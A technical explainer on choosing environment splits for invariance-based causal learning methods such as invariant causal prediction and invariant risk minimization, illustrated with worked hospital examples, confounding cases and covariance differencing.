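# Splitting real data into environments for invariant learning: time periods, regimes and locations

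## What invariance-based methods need from a split of the data

Invariance-based learning is a family of statistical methods for finding relations between predictors and an outcome that stay the same when circumstances change. The methods compare groups of observations, for example from different hospitals, years, market states or regions, and keep a relation only if it holds in every group. Such a relation is more likely to hold when circumstances change again than one that has not been tested under any change, and under stronger assumptions it is also causal. Datasets seldom come with suitable groups, so the analyst usually has to decide how to split the data, and that decision limits what any of these methods can learn.

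*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. One of its examples is vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be much the same in Boston and in Salzburg. But clinicians give vasopressors to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with a higher risk of death, and the strength of that second relation depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. Both relations predict well within one hospital, and only a comparison between hospitals can show that the second varies with local policy.

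Londschien and colleagues measured a modest benefit. They trained models on some of the databases using anchor regression, which penalizes differences between the databases' average prediction errors, and tested them on a database they had left out. For creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, predicted a day ahead, the penalty lowered the squared error by around 1% on several of the left-out databases and by around 3% on the least similar one, from a Chinese children's hospital. Still, on some databases an analyst would need about twice as many local patients to match the improved model. These gains are for a well-chosen penalty strength, and cross-validation on the training databases tended to choose too weak a penalty for the most unusual hospitals.

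*I-SPEC* (2020) reports a sharper trade-off for models that predict intensive-care mortality at three hospitals in one network. It measures performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A model that could use every relation scored 0.88 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.80 at the third hospital. A model restricted to relations that the authors expected to be stable did worse at the training hospital (0.83) but better at the third (0.82).

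### Environments, partitions and pooled training

An environment is a group of observations that the analyst treats as draws from one distribution, which may differ from the distribution of other groups. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: data from ten countries, with each country as an environment, and economic data over time, with each block of consecutive time points as an environment. The partition, or split, is the rule that assigns every observation to an environment, and the variable E records each observation's environment. In the intensive-care study, the main partition treated each database as an environment. The same records could also have been split by year of admission, hospital ward or type of insurance. Two of the nine databases come from a single Boston hospital and are separated by date, because the hospital changed its record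 system in 2008.

*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats the environment label as an index that the experimenter chooses, not as a random draw. So if a dataset holds ten times as many patients from one hospital as from another, the ratio is an accident of how the data were collected, and an invariance method should not treat it as informative.

Ordinary training does read something into it. Pooled training, which machine-learning researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges all rows and looks for the predictor f with the smallest average error. With squared error, and with n_e of the n observations in environment e, it minimizes

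$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} n_e\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_e - f(X_e))^2\big].$$

Minimizing the average error gives the largest environment the most weight and favors any relation that lowers the average, whether or not it is stable across environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that it is also common practice to shuffle the rows before training. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, its popular successor, shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers, which removed the information about which features of a digit stay the same from writer to writer.

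An invariance method looks for an invariant set, meaning a set S of predictors given which the outcome Y has the same distribution in every environment. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) writes this condition as Y ⊥ E | S, which means that once the predictors in S are known, the environment label adds no information about Y. The distribution of the predictors may differ considerably between environments, which is called covariate shift, without violating invariance. If the distribution of Y given the predictors in S changes, which is called concept shift, then S is not invariant.

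The two problems have different remedies. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models built on one site's records generally did worse at other sites, and reweighting the data to correct for covariate shift helped little. This would be expected if the relation between predictors and readmission also differed between sites, but the result does not prove that it did.

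Under Bühlmann's informal conditions, an environment must not act on Y directly or change the mechanism that leads from X to Y, and ideally it should change the distribution of X. A split that violates the first condition can make the method's answer wrong. If the distribution of X barely differs between environments, the method has little to compare.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a procedure with an error guarantee. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) has three steps:

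1. For every set S of predictors, including the empty set, test at level α whether S is invariant.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that all the kept sets have in common.

One of their tests is simple enough to do by hand. The analyst fits one linear regression of Y on the predictors in S to all the data, then compares each environment's residuals with those of all the other environments, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances. The analyst rejects S if the residuals differ by more than would be expected by chance, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

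Write S* for the direct causes of Y and Ŝ for the set that ICP reports. The guarantee is

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

so with α = 0.05 the procedure names a false cause at most one time in twenty. The proof takes two lines. If no environment interferes with the mechanism of Y, and no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its predictors, then S* is itself invariant, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S* survives, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Only the test of that one set matters for the argument, which is why ICP needs no correction for the very large number of sets it tries.

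The guarantee limits false causes but, as Bühlmann notes, has no bearing on power, the chance of finding the true ones. If the environments do not differ at all, Y has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. The guarantee still holds, because an empty answer contains no errors. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP easily collapses to this empty answer when there are too few interventions behind the environments. The answer can be empty even when the environments do differ. In an example from *Invariant Ancestry Search*, the sets {1, 2} and {3} both pass but share no variable, so ICP reports nothing. New environments help as long as they also leave the mechanism of Y unchanged. Peters and colleagues show that, with unlimited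 data, the reported set can then only grow.

The proof also requires the test to be valid. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated tests that compare whole conditional distributions and found that two natural designs wrongly rejected invariant sets in 49.3% and 100% of cases, against a nominal 5%. Such a test often rejects the set of true causes in the first step, so the 1 − α guarantee no longer holds.

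Searching every set of predictors also quickly becomes impractical, because each additional predictor doubles the number of sets. Twenty predictors give more than a million. Gu and colleagues proved that even for linear models and two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would therefore disprove the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP.

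### Invariant risk minimization

ICP also needs predictors that are worth selecting one by one. An image has pixels, and no subset of pixels is the cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into new features, together with a predictor w that works on those features. With R^e for the average error in environment e, invariant risk minimization (IRM) solves

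$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The goal is to find features for which the same predictor is the best possible in every environment and, among these, to choose the ones that predict most accurately.

Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. If green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the best way to use the colour green differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes it violates the constraint. The animal's shape does not have this problem. Training on the pooled pictures would use both colour and shape.

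With squared error, IRM's constraint requires the mean of Y, given the features, to be the same in every environment. ICP requires the whole distribution of Y, given the features, to be the same, so the two methods can give different results. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case in which the coefficient of Y on its cause is always 1 but the noise in Y is larger in some environments. IRM can accept the cause, but ICP rejects it because the residuals have unequal variances, and so accepts no set of features.

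In practice, IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty, an approximation that introduces its own failures. David Lopez-Paz, who introduced the method with three others, now calls the empirical evidence that it outperforms pooled training limited (Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*). The objective is still useful as a statement of the goal, which is to find the most accurate of the invariant predictors. ICP lacks this preference for accuracy, but two regression methods share it, the stabilized regression of Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, and the estimator of Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. Whether the preference is safe depends on the split.

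### A three-variable example

Three variables are enough to show this. Let X1 have variance s², let Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, and let X2 = Y + noise of variance t². The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. X1 is the only cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. For example, X1 could be the severity of an illness at admission, Y the patient's condition a day later, and X2 an instrument's reading of that condition. Then s² depends on the mix of patients a hospital receives, and t² depends on the quality of its equipment.

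Hospital A has s² = 1 and t² = 1. Hospital B has a more varied intake (s² = 3) and the same equipment (t² = 1). There are four sets to test.

The empty set fails because the variance of Y is s² + 1, which is 2 in A and 4 in B. The set {X2} also fails because the slope of Y on X2 is (s² + 1)/(s² + 1 + t²), which is 2/3 in A and 4/5 in B. The set {X1} passes because the slope and the residual variance are 1 in both hospitals. For {X1, X2}, the best weights are t²/(1 + t²) on X1 and 1/(1 + t²) on X2, and the residual variance is t²/(1 + t²). None of these depends on s², so each weight is 1/2 and the residual variance is 0.5 in both hospitals, and the set passes.

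ICP intersects {X1} with {X1, X2} and correctly reports {X1}. A method that selects the most accurate invariant predictor keeps X2, because the error is 0.5 for the pair and 1 for X1 alone. The exact IRM objective, restricted to linear predictors, also keeps X2.

In a hospital with poor equipment, where t² = 9, the equal-weights predictor has an error of (1 + t²)/4 = 2.5, while the error of X1 alone is still 1. But when t² is below 3, the equal-weights predictor has the lower error, so dropping X2 makes predictions worse. Gu and colleagues make the same point with the cows, where a model that ignores the background loses accuracy in any place where most cows do stand on grass.

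If the analyst adds a hospital C with s² = 1 and t² = 3, the best weights there are 3/4 and 1/4 rather than 1/2 and 1/2, so {X1, X2} fails and only {X1} is left. Other splits of the same three hospitals give different results. The table assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of patients from each hospital.

| Split | Sets that pass | ICP reports | Most accurate invariant linear predictor | Its error where t² = 9 |
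|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | 1/2 X1 + 1/2 X2 | 2.5 |
| A, C | empty set, {X1} | nothing | X1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | {X1} | {X1} | X1 | 1 |
| A, B and C shuffled into two random halves | all four | nothing | 5/8 X1 + 3/8 X2 | about 1.66 |

The second row is the reverse of the first. A and C differ in equipment but not in their patients, so the split reveals that X2's relation to Y is unstable but leaves the distribution of X1 unchanged. The variance of Y is 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no predictors, although the accuracy-seeking method now gives the right answer. The last row is equivalent to pooled training, because two random halves have the same distribution. Every relation is therefore invariant between them, and the most accurate one is selected.

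Patel's analysis gives the general rule behind these rows. If the environments meet two conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The first condition, "parent activation", requires every set that lacks a direct cause of Y to show a difference between some pair of environments. The second, "descendant activation", requires the same of every set that includes an effect of Y. The split into A and B meets only the first condition, and the split into A and C meets only the second. Calling environments "diverse" is therefore not very informative, since both pairs of hospitals are diverse in some respect.

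More patients from A and B would not help. The weights are 1/2 and 1/2 in both hospitals at any sample size, and no test on those records can show that X2 depends on the equipment. The analyst would have to know that equipment varies between hospitals and look for a hospital whose equipment differs from that in A and B.

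## Which variables may be used to split the data

Before adding a hospital, or cutting one hospital's records in two, an analyst has to check that the new label leaves the relation between Y and its causes alone. Bühlmann's two conditions, that the environment neither acts directly on Y nor changes the mechanism from X to Y, become one in his formal version. In every environment e, Y has to follow the same equation,

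$$Y^e = f(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e),$$

where the noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the direct causes S*. The distribution of X may change in any way, and ideally it does change.

Splitting by hospital can violate the requirement that the environment not affect Y directly. If Y is a patient's condition a day after admission, better nursing at one hospital that improves every patient's condition by the same amount acts on Y directly. A drug that only one hospital stocks, and that mostly helps the sickest patients, changes the relationship between severity at admission and Y. A hospital that only admits sicker patients causes neither problem. Whether an effect is direct also depends on what the analyst has measured. If staffing is among the predictors X, better nursing acts on Y through X.

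Peters and colleagues applied the condition by hand when they looked for causal links between yeast genes. Their two environments were 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When searching for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out any strain that lacked that gene, because the deletion had acted on Y.

Changing the distribution of X does not guarantee that ICP will find any causes. Peters and colleagues construct a case with two causes, Z1 and Z2, where Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise and Z2 = −Z1 + noise. One environment is undisturbed, a second holds Z1 at zero and a third holds Z2 at zero. If the noise in Z2 has the same distribution as Z1, then Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP finds nothing, though such exact cancellation would be a coincidence. They also prove that, in linear Gaussian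 models whose coefficients do not happen to cancel, a single disturbed environment can reveal all the direct causes of Y if the disturbed variable is a direct cause that every other direct cause feeds into. Disturbing an effect of Y only helps to rule out that effect as a cause.

### Splitting observational data

Often all the records come from one source and nobody has intervened on anything. Peters and colleagues then allow a split on any variable U, other than Y itself, that is not a descendant of Y, meaning that Y does not influence it directly or through other variables. The split can use any function h(U), such as whether U is above its median. Timing is often the best evidence that U is not a descendant of Y, since Y cannot influence something that happened before it.

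The rule rests on an equality of distributions, for every value z that h(U) can take:

$$Y \mid X_{S^*} \;\overset{d}{=}\; Y \mid X_{S^*},\, h(U)=z.$$

Once the direct causes of Y are known, the only remaining variation in Y comes from its noise term ε. In a causal model without loops and with independent noise terms, every variable that is not downstream of Y is determined by noise terms other than ε. If U is not downstream of Y, it therefore carries no information about ε, and the label h(U) adds no information about Y beyond what the direct causes provide. A descendant of Y does carry information about ε, because ε affects it through Y. The argument assumes that no unmeasured confounder influences both the label and Y.

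Peters and colleagues tried the rule on records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The outcome was whether a pupil later completed a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils at the median distance from home to a four-year college, which was 10 miles. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors. At the 90% level it found effects for two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

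Distance precedes the degree, so it is not a descendant of the degree. It may still have a direct effect, because a pupil who lives near a college can save money by staying at home. A strong direct effect should have made the test reject nearly every set of candidate causes, which it did not, but the test could have missed a weaker one. Nobody knows the true causes in this dataset, and Peters and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They also leave open how many of the causes a valid split of this kind can identify.

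The non-descendant rule seems more permissive than Bühlmann's first condition, since a direct cause of Y is not a descendant of Y. The two agree when U is also a predictor, because the equality above then conditions on U. The equality fails if the analyst splits on a direct cause and leaves it out of X. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) are stricter. They require that the label be neither a descendant nor a direct cause of Y, and they keep it out of the candidate sets. For example, when they use continents as environments for national fertility rates, they have to assume that a continent affects fertility only through measured variables such as child mortality.

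Splitting on a predictor causes two problems even when it is legitimate. First, any set that contains U passes automatically, because U determines h(U). This includes {U} itself, so ICP cannot identify any cause except U. Second, Patel observes that invariance has meaning only where the environments overlap, and a cut at the median of U leaves no value of U that occurs in both halves. For sets that include U, a linear test then compares two straight lines fitted to different ranges, so a stable but curved relation can look unstable.

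### Where the label sits in the causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If the environment label's only arrows point to predictors, the true causes of Y pass ICP's test and satisfy IRM's constraint. Other sets of predictors may pass too. If the environment label changes only the causes of Y, as with hospitals A and B in the three-variable example, IRM may still keep an effect of Y.

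The opposite case is a label that depends on the outcome. An analyst might sort patients into those who did well and those who did badly, and look for relations that hold in both groups. Take hospital A, where X1 has variance 1 and Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, and cut its records at Y = 0. Before the cut, the least-squares line of Y on X1 has slope 1 and intercept 0. In the upper half, Y has mean 2/√π ≈ 1.13 and variance 2(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.73. Since X1 equals Y/2 plus independent noise of variance 1/2, its mean there is about 0.56, its variance is 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68, and its covariance with Y is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. The slope is therefore

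$$\frac{1-2/\pi}{1-1/\pi}=\frac{\pi-2}{\pi-1}\approx 0.53,$$

and the intercept is 1.13 − 0.53 × 0.56 ≈ 0.83. The lower half is a mirror image, with the same slope and an intercept of about −0.83.

The causal effect of X1 is still 1 for every patient. The slope falls because a patient with a low X1 reaches the upper half only if the noise is high, so the noise and X1 are negatively correlated within each half. The two slopes agree, but the intercepts differ by about 1.66, so ICP rejects the true cause. It also rejects the other three sets and therefore identifies no causes.

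Splitting on a measured effect of Y can be worse. Suppose the hospital assigns patients to wards according to the instrument reading X2, and the analyst uses the ward as the environment. The set {X2} passes automatically, for the reason given above. {X1} fails because sorting by an effect of Y distorts the relation between Y and its cause, as sorting by Y does, but less strongly. The empty set also fails, so ICP returns {X2}, which is an effect of Y and not a cause. If the analyst had removed X2 from the predictors, no set would have passed.

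A label can also be an effect of both a predictor and the outcome. For example, admission to intensive care may depend on how ill patients were at first and how they are doing now. The table represents this case by a cut on the sum X1 + Y. Every row in the table uses only hospital A and assumes unlimited data.

| Cut at | Line of Y on X1 in the two halves | Sets that pass | ICP reports |
|---|---|---|---|
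| X1 = 0 | slope 1, intercepts 0 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| X2 = 0 | slope 0.73, intercepts ±0.58 | {X2}, {X1, X2} | {X2}, wrongly |
| Y = 0 | slope 0.53, intercepts ±0.83 | none | nothing |
| X1 + Y = 0 | slope 0.48, intercepts ±0.73 | none | nothing |

In general, no set passes if a direct arrow runs between the label and Y, in either direction. If the label is an indirect effect of Y and the predictors include the variables in between, sets that contain those variables can pass, and ICP can make a false claim.

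IRM in its usual form returns the same predictor, 1/2 X1 + 1/2 X2, for all four cuts, and pooled training would have returned it without any split. The usual penalty is the squared rate at which each environment's average error changes as the whole prediction is scaled up or down. For the pooled predictor, this rate is zero in every half. In the last two rows it is zero by symmetry, because reversing all the signs turns each half into the other. The exact constraint has no solution for the cut at Y = 0, since the mean of Y is positive in one half and negative in the other whatever the features are. But the penalty is still zero, and nothing in the training output would alert the analyst to the problem.

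### When the environment acts on Y

In the remaining case, the label is a direct cause of Y. Suppose hospital D is identical to A except that better nursing adds one point to every patient's condition, so Y = X1 + 1 + noise. When Y is regressed on each set of variables, the intercept changes between A and D by 1 for the empty set and for {X1}, by 1/2 for {X1, X2} and by 1/3 for {X2}. No set passes, so ICP reports nothing.

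Peters and colleagues show that this holds generally under faithfulness, the assumption that variables connected in the graph are also dependent in the data, with no exact cancellation. A set of predictors can make Y independent of the label only if it blocks every path between them. A direct arrow between them has no variable along it to condition on, so every set is invalid. If the test is powerful enough to reject them all, the output is empty and therefore contains no false causes.

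Both provisos matter. If the instrument at hospital D also reads half a point too high, the two shifts cancel in the regression of Y on X2. {X2} is then the only set that passes, so ICP identifies X2 as a cause. Limited data can produce the same result without cancellation, because {X2} has the smallest violation of the four. With about 60 patients per hospital, the residual test is likely to detect each of the other three violations but more likely than not to miss this one.

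For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues guarded against such near misses by discarding all results for a gene unless at least one set of predictors had a p-value above 0.1. With the residual test, six of the eight causal links they could check were then correct, where random guessing would get about 9% right. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, nine of 21 were correct. A second test, which compares regression coefficients, did not get worse (three of four correct, then six of seven), but these numbers are too small to show much. The safeguard also distinguishes two kinds of empty answer. If no set fits, the environment may be acting on Y. If many sets fit and share no variable, the environments are probably too similar.

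IRM has no equivalent of an empty answer. For hospitals A and D, the exact constraint again has no solution. Even constant features, which ignore the patient, fail it because the mean of Y differs between the hospitals. However, the usual penalty is zero for any model that always predicts zero, since scaling zero changes nothing, so training can always return a predictor. The penalty is also zero for the prediction X1, which is on average a full point too low at hospital D.

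### Partial invariance

If an analyst suspects that a few environments act on Y but doesn't know which, they can weaken the requirement. Peters and colleagues propose accepting a set that is invariant across all but V of the environments, with V chosen in advance. With ten hospitals and V = 2, a set passes if any of the 45 groups of eight hospitals shows no violation. The set of true causes then still passes if up to two hospitals act on Y, but other sets also pass more easily, so ICP will identify fewer causes.

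If the mechanism of Y changes everywhere, no such subset exists, and a different approach uses the effects of Y. *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (2022) uses the fact that a change in how Y arises also affects Y's descendants. Suppose Y = aX1 + noise, where a differs between hospitals, and X2 = Y + noise as before, with all the noise variances equal to 1. In a new hospital where nobody has recorded Y, a regression of X2 on X1 still has slope a. The best prediction of Y from both variables is 1/2 (aX1) + 1/2 X2. The two weights of 1/2 are the same in every hospital, so the analyst can learn them where Y is known and estimate a in the new hospital. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) extends the idea to changes in the noise variance of Y.

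Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, do the same for outcomes that are categories. Suppose patients either deteriorate or do not. Among patients of a given severity, an instrument reads 10 on average for those who deteriorate and 4 for the rest. If the average reading at that severity in a new hospital is 7, half of those patients must be deteriorating. In general, with g₁ and g₀ for the two group averages at severity x and m for the new hospital's overall average at that severity,

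$$P(\text{deteriorates}\mid x)=\frac{m(x)-g_0(x)}{g_1(x)-g_0(x)}.$$

The first two averages come from the training hospitals, and the third can be computed without outcome data. An outcome with L categories requires L − 1 such effects of Y, unless the analyst assumes a particular form for the probabilities.

In simulations with two categories, the weights of Y's causes lay between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in testing. The method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. Stabilized regression, which looks for fully invariant sets, seldom found any and was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with a known causal structure, and predicted the brightness level of its green light from sensor readings. The three environments restricted the brightness to a low, medium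 or high range, so the environment acted on Y itself. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate whichever environment they left out for testing, while ordinary logistic regression and neural networks were at most about 50% accurate.

These tests suit the method because the mechanisms that produce Y's effects stay fixed, by design in the simulations and through the physics of the sensors in the tunnel. In a hospital, the analyst would have to assume that the instrument responds to a patient's condition in the same way everywhere. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm checks this only across the training environments, and only through the average error in predicting each effect. Without outcomes from the new hospital, the analyst could not tell a miscalibrated instrument there from a change in the patients.

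## Confounding within and across environments

The guarantees described so far assume that no hidden confounder H, an unmeasured variable, influences both the predictors and the outcome. Observational records seldom justify that assumption, and how much a violation matters depends on how H relates to the split. H may have the same distribution and effect in every environment, its distribution or effect may differ between environments, or H may help determine the environment itself, as when ambulances take the frailest patients to one hospital.

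### A confounded example

Let X be the severity of a patient's illness at admission and Y the severity a day later. Severity at admission depends on the patient's frailty H, which nobody recorded, and on the acute illness V. Frailty also slows recovery:

$$X = H + V,\qquad Y = X + H + \varepsilon.$$

H, V and the noise ε are independent and normal with mean zero, and ε has variance 1. One extra point of X raises Y by one point, so the true effect is 1. Writing h and v for the variances of H and V, the regression of Y on X has

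$$\text{slope} = 1+\frac{h}{h+v},\qquad \text{residual variance} = 1+\frac{hv}{h+v}.$$

The bias in the slope equals the share of the variance of X that comes from frailty. In the first hospital h = v = 1, so the slope and the residual variance are both 1.5. The table pairs this hospital with three possible second hospitals. Its last column concerns covariance differencing, a remedy described later in this section.

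| Second hospital | Slope there | Residual variance there | Effect according to covariance differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied acute illness (h = 1, v = 3) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| More varied frailty (h = 3, v = 1) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Both more varied (h = 2, v = 2) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the confounder is the same everywhere, but the true cause still fails the invariance test. Acute illness varies more in the second hospital, which reduces frailty's share of the variation in X and lowers the slope. The empty set also fails because the variance of Y rises from 6 to 8, so ICP identifies no causes. IRM restricted to linear features can satisfy its constraint only by giving X zero weight.

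The slope in the last row is stable but wrong. X satisfies IRM's exact constraint with a coefficient of 1.5, while ICP can reject X because the residual variance rises from 1.5 to 2. A standard power calculation gives a sample size of about 380 patients per hospital for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% level.

A test of residuals has the opposite weakness in the first row. One line fitted to both hospitals has slope 4/3 and leaves residual variances of 1.56 and 1.78. Detecting that difference takes nearly 1,800 patients per hospital, while comparing the two hospitals' slopes directly, 1.5 against 1.25, takes about 150. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) notes that ICP's residual tests can miss changes in coefficients. For data without hidden confounding, it requires both the coefficients and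 the squared error to be constant. That requirement would exclude X in all three rows.

Comparing both quantities is still not a complete safeguard. Suppose the variances stay at 1 but average frailty and average acute illness are both one point higher in the second hospital. Mean X is then 2 points higher and mean Y is 3 points higher, so patients in both hospitals lie around the same line, with slope 1.5, intercept 0 and residual variance 1.5. The empty set fails because mean Y has changed. ICP therefore reports the correct set, {X}, but with a coefficient that is 50% too large. The two hospitals' lines coincide only if the shifts are exactly equal, which faithfulness rules out, but in a modest sample approximately equal shifts would give the same result.

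The effect of frailty can also differ between hospitals. If frailty has twice the effect in the second hospital, so that Y = X + 2H + ε, the slope there is 2 even though X has the same distribution in both hospitals.

### When the confounder decides the environment

Now suppose that all patients come from one population with h = v = 1, and that ambulances take those with above-average frailty to hospital 2 and the rest to hospital 1. Within each hospital, the variance of H falls to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, and its mean is about +0.80 or −0.80. The slope of Y on X is about 1.27 in both hospitals, but the intercepts are +0.59 and −0.59. Two patients with the same severity at admission therefore have different expected outcomes depending on their hospital, even though both hospitals treat patients the same way.

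ICP rejects both {X} and the empty set. More generally, under faithfulness, if an unmeasured variable directly influences both the label and Y, conditioning on recorded variables can't make the two independent, just as it can't when there is a direct arrow between them. However, with a weaker sorting rule and few patients, ICP could fail to reject {X}.

An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether frail people go to hospital 2 or whether something about hospital 2 makes its patients frail. The general reason, which Ni (2026) gives in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, is that a chain of causes and a common cause imply the same conditional independences. Only knowledge of the referral process can settle the question. The answer matters for prediction because a new ambulance policy would change the mix of patients in each hospital in the first case and how frail the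 patients become in the second.

### What ICP still guarantees

Peters and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee than the one for direct causes, and it survives when a confounder is present but the environments leave it alone. Bühlmann states it as

$$P\big(\hat S \subseteq \mathrm{an}(Y)\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where an(Y) is the set of ancestors of Y, meaning its direct and indirect causes. The result requires faithfulness.

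The difference shows up if the hospitals in the first row of the table also record V, for instance through a blood marker of the acute illness. Since Y = V + 2H + ε, the set {V} passes, with a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 5 in both hospitals. The set {V, X} also passes, because X − V equals H, the patient's frailty, which gives Y = 2X − V + ε. ICP returns the variable in both sets, V, which affects Y only through X.

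So V is an indirect cause of Y. Its coefficient is 1 in one accepted set and −1 in the other. An analyst who suspects hidden confounding can treat ICP's output as a list of direct or indirect causes of Y, but should not read the coefficients as direct effects.

### Comparing covariances between environments

If the confounder is constant, its contribution can be subtracted out. At the true effect, what remains of Y is Y − X = H + ε, and the covariance of this remainder with X is h. Least squares chooses the coefficient that makes this covariance zero, which is wrong whenever there is confounding. Covariance differencing requires only that the covariance be the same in both hospitals. That condition determines the coefficient:

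$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_2(X,Y)-\mathrm{cov}_1(X,Y)}{\mathrm{var}_2(X)-\mathrm{var}_1(X)}=\frac{5-3}{4-2}=1.$$

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) developed this estimator for linear models in *Causal Dantzig*. They assume that environments only add disturbances to the predictors, unrelated to the existing noise. The equation for Y must stay the same, and so must the covariance between the errors in X and the error in Y. With several predictors, the two differences become a vector and a matrix, and the matrix must be invertible. Two environments can then be enough for any number of predictors, without a search through subsets of them.

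The method also tolerates measurement error. If hospitals record X with an independent error of variance 2, the slopes fall to 0.75 and 0.83, but both differences stay at 2 and the estimate is still 1. The estimate also stays the same if the error in recording Y differs between hospitals.

Merging environments does not violate the condition, so an analyst with ten hospitals can combine them into two groups. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend merging when each group is homogeneous, because the larger samples reduce the variance of the estimate. If several environments differ strongly and in different ways, merging can average out these differences, so it may be better to keep them separate.

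The estimate is unreliable when the denominator is small. If v rose only from 1 to 1.1, the difference in the variance of X would be 0.1, and with 1,000 patients per hospital the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13.

A larger sample does not help if the confounder changes. When h rises to 3 and v stays at 1, the formula gives (7 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 2. In general it gives

$$1+\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta h+\Delta v},$$

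so the bias is now the share of the *change* in the variance of X that comes from frailty. If both variances double, this share is the same as before and differencing returns 1.5, no better than least squares.

The wrong answer of 2 satisfies the method's condition exactly. Since Y − 2X = ε − V, the coefficient 2 removes frailty from the remainder, and the remainder's covariance with X is −1 in both hospitals. The same records would arise if the true effect were 2, V were the constant confounder and H were harmless variation in X, so no test on X and Y can distinguish the two cases. The analyst needs outside evidence that acute illness varied between hospitals and frailty did not.

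Zhang and colleagues use the same condition for data with hidden confounders. They call a coefficient vector β hidden-invariant if, for every predictor j and every pair of environments e and f,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_j^e(Y^e-X^e\beta)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[X_j^f(Y^f-X^f\beta)\big].$$

Their estimator minimizes the average squared error, plus λ times the squared violations of this condition, plus a penalty on the number of predictors. Because the objective still includes prediction error, a finite λ leaves some bias. In the first row of the table, with the hospitals weighted equally and no penalty on the number of predictors, the minimizer is 1 + 1/(3 + 4λ). This equals the pooled slope of 1.33 at λ = 0 and falls to 1.02 at λ = 10.

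In simulations with two hidden variables and four true causes, this estimator had a smaller coefficient error than Causal Dantzig and NegDRO and recovered the exact set of causes more often than either. Only the noise in the predictors differed between the simulated environments, as the condition requires, so the simulations do not show how the estimator behaves when the confounder changes.

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegDRO, which looks for coefficients whose squared error is equal in all environments by minimizing the worst weighted combination of the environments' errors, with some negative weights allowed. In the first row of the example, the true effect gives an error of h + 1 = 2 in both hospitals, and no other coefficient gives equal errors. Wang and colleagues show that two environments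 can be enough for any number of predictors, under weaker conditions than Causal Dantzig needs, but they too assume additive interventions. When h rises to 3, the only coefficient with equal errors is again 2.

The yeast study provides some evidence from real experiments. Bühlmann reports that only ICP and Causal Dantzig ranked predicted gene effects better than random guessing. The deletions changed particular genes by design, which makes additive disturbances more plausible there than in a comparison of hospitals.

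### Environments as instruments

Economists have long used a related idea called an instrument, which is a variable that shifts X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. An environment label can serve as an instrument if it meets these conditions. The effect of X on Y is then the difference in mean Y between the environments divided by the difference in mean X.

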